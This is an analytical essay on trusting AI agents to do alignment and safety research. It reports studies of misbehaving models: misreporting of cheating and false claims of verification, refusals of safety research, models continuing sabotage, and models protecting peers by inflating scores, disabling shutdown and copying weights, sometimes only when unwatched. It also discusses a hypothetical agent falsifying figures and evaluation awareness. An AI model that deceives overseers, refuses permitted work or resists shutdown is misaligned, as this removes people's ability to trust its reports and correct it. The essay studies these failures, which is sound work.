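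These are large improvements, but developers may fix the behaviour they test for without fixing similar behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI designed its cybersecurity test in response to the Hugging Face incident. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. More fundamentally, evaluators can count false reports only when they know the truth. Published rates therefore come mostly from tasks that are easy to check, and could poorly predict how an agent behaves in research where nobody knows the right answer.

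### Did the agent hide the flaw or miss it?

Even when reviewers find a fault, they may not know what kind it is. Suppose an agent tests a model for deception using some questions that were in the model's training data, and the agent's report doesn't mention this. The agent failed in integrity if it noticed the overlap and left it out, or in competence if it never noticed, but the report could be identical either way.

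Sometimes an agent's written reasoning shows whether it misreported its work knowingly. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out its cheating in summaries for users, while calling it cheating in its own reasoning. The model also claimed in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. The misleading summaries are hard to explain by ignorance, but most cases are less clear.

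Asking an agent directly about its work helps less than it might seem to. Greenblatt had AIs write a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but each question already contained the answer to one of the steps. The model presented a neat sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, yet spotted the problem at once when asked whether there were any issues. It may have noticed the problem earlier and not mentioned it, or it may have checked properly only when asked. Greenblatt found that other AIs working on the same code also often failed to mention cheating they had not done themselves, which suggests that some of the silence comes from inattention rather than concealment. Greenblatt admits that in many of these examples it is unclear how much of the problem is due to alignment and how much to ability.

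An agent may also be unaware of a flaw because it avoided finding out. Greenblatt reported, with less confidence, that models seemed to avoid testing a whole program from start to finish and to choose narrow tests they were likely to pass. Such an agent could truthfully say it knew of no problems. Hardwig would call this avoidance a lack of conscientiousness, and it doesn't fit neatly under either competence or integrity.

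Reviewers could check whether the undisclosed faults make the results look better or worse. If 20 such faults were honest mistakes, equally likely to do either, there would be only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that 18 or more would make the results look better. A count that lopsided would be good evidence of bias, but not of deliberate concealment, because honest researchers also tend to look harder for errors when a result disappoints them.

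It matters whether an agent missed a flaw or hid it, because more skill should help only with missed flaws. The distinction also affects any estimate of how much research depends on integrity. Suppose reviewers find 100 undisclosed flaws of equal seriousness. From the logs, they can tell that the agent knew about 20 and missed 30, but they can't classify the other 50. Dishonesty could then account for anything from 20 to 70 per cent of the harm, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether dishonesty or honest error was the larger problem.

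## Does alignment research also require benevolence?

The company assessing its new model could be sure of its AI agent's integrity and still get a poor safety assessment if the agent doesn't care how the assessment turns out.

The company gives this agent a list of twelve tests. For one test, the agent writes fifty easy questions and accurately reports that they are easy, though it could have written much harder ones with another day's work. The company also tells it to run a test 1,000 times, but at a setting that makes the model give the same answer every time. The agent does so and reports no deception in 1,000 runs, although 999 of them added no information. No test covers how the model behaves when it works alongside copies of itself, so the agent never checks this.

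The 1,000 runs come closest to dishonesty, because a reader will probably take them as strong evidence. If the agent knows that, a strict standard of honesty would require it to explain that they aren't. The easy questions and the missing test don't compromise its integrity. A benevolent agent would have written harder questions, questioned the pointless instruction and spent some time considering what else could go wrong, though it would also need the skill to do these things well.

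### Could honest reports be enough?

People can make their own decisions if they have honest reports. The company could end every project by asking the agent how hard it tried, which instructions seemed pointless, and whether anything looked worrying. An honest agent would answer truthfully, so the company could replace the easy questions and rerun the useless test. This also leaves people, rather than the agent, to decide what is good for them.

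Rules can also partly substitute for benevolence. Without a rule, an agent that leaves out a worrying sign would be failing in benevolence. If the company requires agents to report anything that might change its decision to release a model, the same omission breaks a rule and is a failure of integrity.

But an agent that never looked for other dangers can honestly answer that it noticed none. A rule requiring it to look would still leave open where to look and for how long. If the new model could be dangerous in 20 equally likely ways and the company has thought of 15, then even if the agent tests perfectly for those 15, a quarter of the danger remains, and nobody at the company knows to ask about it.

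### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called "Scientist AI" that would be honest without wanting anything. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only actions would be to give probabilities. It would also start each query afresh, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

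Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing and may pick up human motives from it. Scientist AI would treat each sentence as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true. If a company states that its product is safe, the system would record that the company said so and separately estimate whether the product is safe.

A hidden goal could still arise during training. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the system assigns shorter theories a higher initial probability. Each extra bit of description halves that probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable initially. They add that this threat needs more research.

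Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present a newer version of the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. "Disinterested" means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold (invented figures), the chance would be at most one in a million.

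They argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them. The proof also covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors, and leaves out honest mistakes and misuse.

Scientist AI is attractive for safety assessments because it has no stake in the answer. The 2025 paper contrasts it with an untrusted agent, which might give safety researchers code with back doors they can't detect. But someone still has to ask Scientist AI about the right dangers.

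### Does choosing experiments bring goals back?

Scientist AI could help with that, because under the 2025 proposal it would also suggest experiments, favouring those likely to provide the most information about which theory is right. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the new model is deceptive, a perfect test provides one bit of information. A test right 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one right 60 per cent of the time provides only 0.03. People would then run the chosen experiment and add the result to the data.

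Seeking information looks like a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system choosing experiments this way might try to tamper with its sources of information. They would exclude tampering from the experiments it can consider and use Scientist AI itself to screen out dangerous experiments. That seems reasonable if people read each suggestion before acting on it, but riskier if software runs thousands of experiments automatically.

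Information gain also doesn't measure what is at stake. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the new model prefers short answers and a 2 per cent chance that it is deceptive. A perfect test of the first question provides one bit, and a perfect test of the second provides 0.14. The trivial question therefore ranks about seven times higher on information alone. People can tell the system to give deception more weight, but it is then pursuing a goal they chose. This need not be dangerous, but it means that somebody has to care which questions get answered.

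More recent accounts allow goals outside the predictor. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, put planning in a "scaffold", software built around the predictor. People assign the goal, the scaffold proposes actions and the predictor estimates the harm each might do. *The Scientist AI*, from Bengio's organisation LawZero, similarly describes a generator of ideas whose output a neutral estimator checks. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the approach is more compatible with agency than his earlier presentations had suggested.

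The 2026 proof does not cover the safety of agents built this way. A scaffold that ran a safety assessment would have to choose which dangers to pursue and when to stop, so finding the five dangers that nobody thought of would depend on the scaffold or the people directing it.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system barred from actively seeking information will fall behind its rivals, and that it may be impossible to understand cause and effect without acting. People can answer the second objection by running the experiments themselves, but that takes time, which strengthens the first objection.

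### A stake in the successor

An agent that does have goals may care about the outcome for the wrong reasons. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* quotes David Mannheim's observation that models building better models are creating their own replacements. A human assessor in that position would have a conflict of interest.

The agent might give a safe successor a failing result to avoid being replaced, or train the successor to share its goals. If it favours other AI systems, it might pass a dangerous one. Because these biases can skew results in opposite directions, the company can't correct for them by making every result a little more or less cautious. Asking another copy of the agent might not help, because the copy could have the same stake in the result.

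Integrity would require the agent to declare its conflict of interest and report its results truthfully. It might still search less hard for findings that count against it, and benevolence would give it a reason to keep looking. How much this matters depends on whether AI systems act to protect themselves or one another.

### Models that declined safety research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this kind of behaviour in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which an AI evaluator simulated the research assistant's users and computer systems. The tasks involved monitoring or changing a model, for instance to make it less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios that model was the one under test.

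AISI found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help, and did so much more often with safety research than with research in a field like mathematics. Removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference to refusals. That counts against self-interest as the explanation, although a model could still have expected the experimental model to replace it.

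Some of the models' stated reasons favoured AI systems, such as the argument that self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. Others favoured human control, such as objections to helping train themselves or changing live systems without proper human approval. AISI's researchers also met refusals outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text describing the scenarios because the research involved deception.

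An open refusal delays the research but leaves integrity intact, since everyone knows the work isn't done. The runs without a user were harder to interpret. In those runs, the two models often used a tool meant to signal completion before they had attempted the task, perhaps because they had no other way to stop.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* used 297 scenarios. Refusals had almost disappeared in the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and again no model began sabotage unprompted. In a second test, the models took over work that another model had already started to sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, what it told users differed from its private reasoning.

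Every model could reliably tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so the models may behave differently when deployed. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who ran the tests, also found that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely to mention, unprompted, that it was being tested, which makes its perfect score less reassuring.

The drop in refusals could mean that newer models care more about safety research, or only that they are more obedient. Kirk and colleagues add that all the models sometimes completed only part of a task. The models may not have cared about the work, or they may have found it too hard.

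### Models that protected other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found much more resistance when another model faced shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that they tested seven models at a fictional company. Each model had to evaluate another model or manage its files, and doing the job properly would get the other model shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown.

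All seven models protected other models at significant rates. They raised a failing model's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the model's weights (the numbers that define it) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. The models also protected those they had worked with badly, though less often. Some graded accurately when they thought people were watching but inflated scores otherwise.

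Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to the shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

The researchers suggest that the models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying what safety training had taught them about harm too broadly. The models may also have had a real motive to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion of "something resembling AI solidarity". Lu and Bengio suggest that the models could have been imitating human drives, since protecting another AI does nothing for the user's task.

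Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments tried to save *themselves* largely because the prompts stressed the importance of the goal. Scheming almost vanished without that wording. Dawn Song, who led the new study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents in the test, which could have suggested a story for them to act out. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when the researchers used software that companies use to run real agents, although the situation was still invented.

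The explanation matters because a model with an overly broad idea of harm would be benevolent toward the wrong party, whereas a model that was role-playing would not be acting from benevolence at all. Researchers could learn more by testing whether models also protect human employees from dismissal, which Song's team has not yet studied. If they did, solidarity among AI systems would be a less likely explanation.

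An agent running a safety assessment is in a similar position to these evaluators, because a model that fails may never be released. If the agent raised a model's scores to save it, the company could release a dangerous model.

### When good intentions distort a result

An agent might also distort an assessment to protect the public. For example, the company might plan to release the new model if it behaves dangerously in less than 3 per cent of tests. The agent finds a rate of 2 per cent but considers the limit reckless, so it reports 4 per cent, which delays the release for months. If the agent is right about the danger, the false figure could prevent a disaster.

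The company cannot tell whether the agent is right, and the practice would make later warnings less credible. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. If an honest assessor raises the alarm for 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones, a flagged model has a 67 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a well-meaning assessor flags just as many dangerous models but also 45 per cent of the safe ones, to be careful, that chance falls to 18 per cent. A company that discovered this would have good reason to ignore the next alarm, even if it were genuine.

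The agent could instead report 2 per cent and argue that the limit is too high, or openly refuse to approve the release. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* hopes for such advisers, which would recognise that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building ever better AI) is dangerous and advise against it. It also warns that developers have an incentive to train such concerns away. Honest advice can therefore fail where a false figure would have worked. But if the agent adjusts its figures to get the decision it wants, the company can't rely on them to make decisions.

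### Whose good, and who has the last word?

In the 1995 model, benevolence is directed at the trusting party, which here is the company, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people. The company's managers may also prefer reassurance to the truth. *Good AI Epistemics* compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health more than the patient's wishes and has duties to public health that can override both. Likewise, the agent would tell the managers about a danger they don't want to hear about. Whether it should also tell a regulator against the company's orders is much harder to settle.

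Some people would rather require the agent to obey human correction, letting people stop, retrain or replace it even if it disagrees. The advantage is that people and the agent don't need to agree about what is good. An obedient Sonnet 4.5 would have helped with the safety research, and an obedient Gemini 3 Pro would have let the other model be shut down.

Obedience has the same gap as honesty, though, because nobody will order the agent to look for a danger nobody has thought of. Obedience also makes the research only as safe as the people giving the orders, since an obedient agent would stop raising concerns if the company told it to.

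An agent could combine the two by looking for dangers and objecting on its own initiative, while still stopping when told to. Some of the refusals in AISI's first study came fairly close to this. The models offered recommendations and left changes to live systems for people to approve, but they were still refusing a simulated user's request to make those changes.

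## Can honest AI research still fail for lack of competence?

An agent could report everything truthfully, look for dangers nobody asked about, stop when told to, and still reach the wrong conclusion. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* imagines a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of difficult economic decisions and gets them badly wrong for lack of the necessary skills.

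In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about safety research. They set aside cases where AI agents sabotage the work, or where the agents find no way to align the next model and everyone knows it. Even then, they argue, a company could end up with a safety assessment that looks compelling but is catastrophically wrong. This is the strongest argument against the view that such research depends mainly on integrity. In the formula for expected losses, *m* would be zero, but the loss from honest error could still be enormous.

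### Where human judgement goes wrong

People do some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

Random mistakes would be less of a problem than shared ones. If five reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, and adding more reviewers with the same bias would not improve it.

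Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They corrected the error because they kept testing their ideas. This kind of correction has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. It might come too late in alignment, because a company that trusts an overoptimistic assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

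Research on making AI more capable has less of this problem because developers can train a model, run a benchmark and try again. The same is true of the alignment research that *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares to normal science.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways an assessment can go wrong. In an output-level failure, a single result is wrong. For example, an agent might conclude that a model is honest when the model had only learned to recognise the test. In an aggregation-level failure, the results are sound but the assessment combines them badly, as in the earlier example of five experiments that share a mistaken assumption.

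### What a shared flaw does to an assessment

A shared flaw can matter a lot even if it accounts for only part of the risk of error. Suppose a safety assessment rests on three results, each with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and fails only if all three are wrong. If the errors are independent, the risk of failure is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each result's error comes from one shared flaw, such as a mistaken theory of how models acquire goals. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is mistaken, in which case all three results are wrong. Otherwise, each result has a separate 11.1 per cent chance of being wrong, which keeps its total at 20 per cent. The risk that all three are wrong is then:

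0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%

The second figure is almost 13 times the first, although no single result has become less reliable. A company willing to accept a 1 per cent risk would go ahead on the first figure and stop on the second.

More evidence of the same kind barely helps. With ten results instead of three, the risk would be about one in ten million if the results were independent, but still 10 per cent with the shared flaw. With three results, halving the chance of separate errors through more careful experiments would only reduce the risk from 10.1 to 10.0 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to 5.1 per cent, so the most valuable skill here is noticing what the results have in common.

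Combining evidence from many papers into one assessment can be difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that correlations between the papers' errors can change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. A company could simplify its assessment by relying on a few key papers, but it would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose them. Safety engineers have proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but this works only for dependencies that somebody has noticed.

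### How often do AI systems make the same mistake?

The correlation in this example is invented, but it is close to some that researchers have measured. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In the example above, any two results are both wrong 11.1 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation of 0.44.

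Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences related, such as whether one followed from the other, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

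Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *φ* is the average correlation. For this panel the estimate is about 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.6. On the same measure, people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions. The comparison favors people, because when most of them make the same mistake, it counts as the right answer.

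*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with voting. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model (90.5 per cent). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

Using models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the models' internal judgements, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share also depends on how accurate each model is, so adding a model from a different family can bring no benefit if that model is less accurate.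 But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

These experiments asked several models the same questions, whereas a safety assessment combines answers to different ones. Two studies by the same agent might or might not share a bad assumption. The experiments are therefore evidence that AI errors overlap, but they can't show how often that overlap would make an assessment fail.

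### Why might AI errors be harder to spot than human ones?

Human researchers also share assumptions and combine evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI to do worse, but their case rests mainly on argument, and some of the reasons have better evidence than others.

Correlation between models' errors has the most data behind it. Copies of one model share their weights and training, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, and the choice of questions may explain part of the gap between models and humans.

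Optimisation pressure can also make errors harder to spot, because developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice. Suppose agents make 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. Reviewers catch half the errors overall. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain, and reviewers catch only 18 per cent of them. The number they miss still falls from 50 to 41, so the research can improve even as its errors become harder to spot.

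Training a model on human feedback can also make reviewers worse at judging its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), reviewers' error rate rose after this training from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on one set of questions and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming tasks. The training made answers more convincing without necessarily making them more correct. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often. These were 2024 models, but companies still face the problem wherever they can't measure correctness directly.

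Bowkis and colleagues also expect "alien mistakes" that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The evidence is thin, and some of it suggests that AI errors resemble human ones. Spiro found that the topics on which models' forecasts were biased closely matched those on which people had been biased before ChatGPT existed, although the comparison covered only five topics. If AI errors resemble human ones, reviewers will have a better idea of where to look, but they may make the same errors themselves.

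The volume of AI research could hide mistakes too. Ten results have 45 possible pairwise dependencies and 100 results have 4,950, and Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two papers do. Reviewers with thousands of pages to read will probably also feel pressure to hurry, though how much this matters depends on whether the company slows down to let them catch up.

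Their remaining reason concerns AI systems much more capable than people. A method for aligning such a system might use concepts that no human can understand, and then nobody could find any errors in it. Nobody can test this prediction until such systems exist.

### Is it really incompetence?

Much of the present-day evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite is about dishonesty, such as the overselling and cheating described earlier. An agent can oversell or cheat without scheming. So even if safety assessments can fail without scheming, they might not fail often with honest agents.

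The mistakes in combining evidence are better examples of incompetence, because an agent can make them in good faith. So are the compelling but false mathematical proofs from 2025 that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, but there is no equivalent check for a judgement about what an experiment implies.

In a 2026 comment, the computer scientist Wei Dai distinguished AI that doesn't try very hard, because it cares more about appearing to succeed, from AI that tries hard and makes "innocent" mistakes. Dai suggested that the second problem may be more serious because it is less visible. People notice poor effort even on fairly easy tasks, which gives developers a reason to fix it. If they do, and the AI comes to seem well aligned, it may still be unable to solve hard alignment problems reliably, and may produce solutions that look good both to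 people and to itself.

In a hypothetical example, reviewers reject six of an agent's ten studies because the agent skipped steps, and one of the other four contains a subtle reasoning mistake. After better training, the agent skips nothing and reviewers accept all ten studies. If one in four still contains a reasoning mistake, the company now accepts an average of 2.5 flawed studies instead of one, and it no longer sees the sloppy work that made it cautious.

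Dai is comparing mistakes with poor effort, though, and a competent schemer would be harder to notice than either. A mistake also isn't more harmful just because it is less visible. If the flawed studies concern minor questions, the company is better off with the improved agent.

### Can flawed judges train a good researcher?

Developers usually deal with incompetence through more training, which requires someone to recognise good work. Yudkowsky challenged this approach in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* with an example about Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Suppose that in 2020 the foundation had wanted an AI that would tell it if its forecasts about advanced AI were groundless, but could train the AI only on its own writing. Suppose also that whenever it ran an essay contest about its own mistakes, the judges gave the prize to someone who said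 that AI was even less of a risk than the foundation thought. Yudkowsky asked how the foundation could use those verdicts to train an AI with better views than its own. Some commenters objected that the example misrepresented the foundation's forecasts, but his question doesn't depend on what those forecasts were.

Joshua Clymer, whose article they were discussing, replied at length in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Clymer summarises the objection from Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that if people can't do the research themselves, an AI they train will repeat their bad ideas. People only have to grade the work, not produce it, but this advantage may be small. Clymer recalls, for example, that in a 2021 debate over how fast AI would advance, both sides made reasonable points and people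 were confused about which was right.

Integrity is no defence against this problem, because an AI trained on bad judgements could sincerely believe them.

Clymer proposes training agents to improve their beliefs rather than to hold particular ones. Graders would assess how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and let them debate. The graders wouldn't need to know the right answer, only to recognise good steps toward it. To test this approach, developers could withhold research published after 2020 and see how much of it the agents discover.

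One critic replied that the same problem arises when graders judge how carefully an AI reasons. If they reward the appearance of careful reasoning, they will get output that looks carefully reasoned, and telling how careful it really is takes time and expertise. Clymer thinks that agents trained to look for subtle flaws would find them at least as well as people do, and claims only that the result would be better than what people would otherwise conclude. That standard is reasonable for choosing between AI and human researchers, but a company that matched the best human judgement could still release a dangerous model.

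Clymer also accepts that the method fails if the agents are badly misaligned at the start or become so as their work gets harder, so skill at research can't replace integrity here.

In the earlier discussion, Clymer sketched how trust might extend to much longer projects. An AI that imitates a top researcher working for three months would build one that imitates six months of work, and so on, reaching 32 years after seven doublings. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 30 per cent. Clymer suggested that a diverse population of copies could notice and repair one another's faults. The findings on correlated errors are a reason not to rely on this, because copies that share a fault may not see it. Clymer later called the scheme "very suboptimal" and said it was only an illustration.

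The two sides disagree mainly about whether good reasoning habits carry over from questions people can grade to questions they can't. Student loans and old research problems can provide some evidence, but the hardest parts of alignment may differ from both.

### What deference needs besides the absence of scheming

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately and asks what else they would need before handing AIs nearly all the work of managing AI risk.

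The AIs would need sound judgement where feedback is poor or absent. They would have to decide, for example, when to make their successors more capable and when to spend more time on safety, and they might never learn whether another choice would have been better. They would also have to anticipate safety problems. In addition, they would need skill in messy conceptual work, which even an agent that is an excellent programmer can lack. Before an agent can test whether a model has a hidden goal, somebody has to work out what having a goal means for such a system and what would count as evidence of one.

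Companies may not develop these abilities by default. They have a strong commercial reason to improve AI at short tasks with quick results, and less reason to improve its judgement on questions that nobody can settle. Greenblatt therefore wants developers to work on the neglected abilities. Making the AI more capable in general would be riskier, because more capable AIs are more likely to be schemers and harder to control if they are. Greenblatt recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum ability required, so a company whose agent is honest but not quite good enough can't simply switch to the most powerful model available.

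Greenblatt suggests the level of top human experts in safety research as a target. Greenblatt mostly rejects the idea that these experts' many disagreements show that nobody's judgement is good enough. Poor choices within the range of reasonable expert opinion might make the work perhaps five times slower, but experiments would settle many disputes, and AIs could pursue several strategies at once. Greenblatt also hopes that the first AIs people defer to would improve their own judgement and that of their successors. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, with a good start and about a month's lead over outside threats, these AIs would have a chance of over 90 per cent of managing the risks.

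Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to be less optimistic. If an agent would later discover its mistake, the main harm is delay. But if the mistake is in the assessment that decides whether to release the next model, the release goes ahead without that delay, and the next model may help produce the following assessment. The level of competence needed for deference therefore depends on how many mistakes the AIs could safely make and learn from.

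If an AI ran good experiments but had poor strategic judgement, people could keep making the strategic decisions for a while. This would reduce the harm from the weakness, but only if they knew about it.

### Does integrity limit the harm of incompetence?

Greenblatt wants AIs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the claims they make with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be right. This requires both the competence to work out how likely a claim is to be wrong and the integrity to report that estimate. In the example of the three results, an agent that calculates a 0.8 per cent risk because it missed the shared flaw lacks competence, while one that calculates 10.1 per cent and reports 0.8 per cent lacks integrity.

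Calibration alone is not enough. If one new model in ten is dangerous, an agent that assigns every model a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated, but its assessments are useless for deciding which models to release.

Admitting doubt can still prevent a good deal of harm. In the original research case, the agent got four of 20 pieces of work wrong, reviewers caught 30 per cent of the errors, and the expected loss was 140. Suppose the agent is allowed to mark five pieces as doubtful, and reviewers check those closely enough to catch every error. The rest get the usual review.

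| Agent | Errors among the five marked pieces | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hides its doubts and marks nothing | – | 140 |
| Honest, but its doubts are no better than chance | 1 | 105 |
| Honest, with good knowledge of its limits | 3 | 35 |

Honesty saves 35 even when the agent's doubts don't predict its errors, because reviewers look more closely at five pieces. Picking five at random would work as well. Most of the benefit comes from combining honesty with self-knowledge, which agents may lack, as the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggested for open-ended tasks.

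Integrity also helps even if the agent doubts nothing. If it lists the assumptions behind each result, a careful reviewer might notice that all three rest on the same theory of how models acquire goals, and could then recalculate the risk. But an agent can list only the assumptions it knows it is making. A 19th-century physicist might well have left the aether off such a list, and a colleague with the same training might not have noticed the omission.

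## How much alignment research can be checked?

Alignment researchers can run experiments, and a computer can score the answers to some of their questions. How much a company has to rely on an agent's honesty therefore depends on which part of the research it gives the agent.

### Three kinds of research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, a score is enough to judge the result. For example, a developer who wants a model to flatter users less can measure how often it flatters them before and after a change in training.

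"Normal science" takes more judgement, because people have to decide whether an experiment was good and what its result means. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid its reward hacking without removing it. Other researchers can repeat that training, or propose a different explanation and test its predictions.

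In conceptual research, no test is available when people need to judge the work, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include attempts to define agency and early proposals for having AIs debate each other. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions. Mathematics is of limited help because, as Carlsmith points out, a proof can't show that a formal definition of agency captures what people mean by the word.

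Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. It has some advantages over those fields because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

One objection is that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. Suppose some sources give the time nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal as about 1 millisecond, while others give 10. Repeating the experiments might confirm both figures, because the shorter one could be the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, which is a different process. Somebody has to ask whether an experiment measures what the researchers think it does, and the same is true of a benchmark meant to measure deception.

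Carlsmith's definition partly answers this, because once somebody suggests the explanation, another experiment can test it. But if an AI reviewer reports that a study has overlooked nothing, people have no specific claim to test, so even in a field with plenty of experiments, they depend on the reviewer's competence to notice problems and its integrity to mention them.

### Ten faults with a score

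In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents "number go up" work. The agents had to find ways to train ten faults out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. An agent proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. AI monitors checked that the code matched the paper and did not use test data or copy a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and kept working for up to 48 hours.

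Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and they combined the results with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by improving only the easiest benchmark. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40 per cent, compared with 57 for an ordinary average, and a method that made no progress on at least one benchmark would score zero.

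| Fault | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model in the transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7× |
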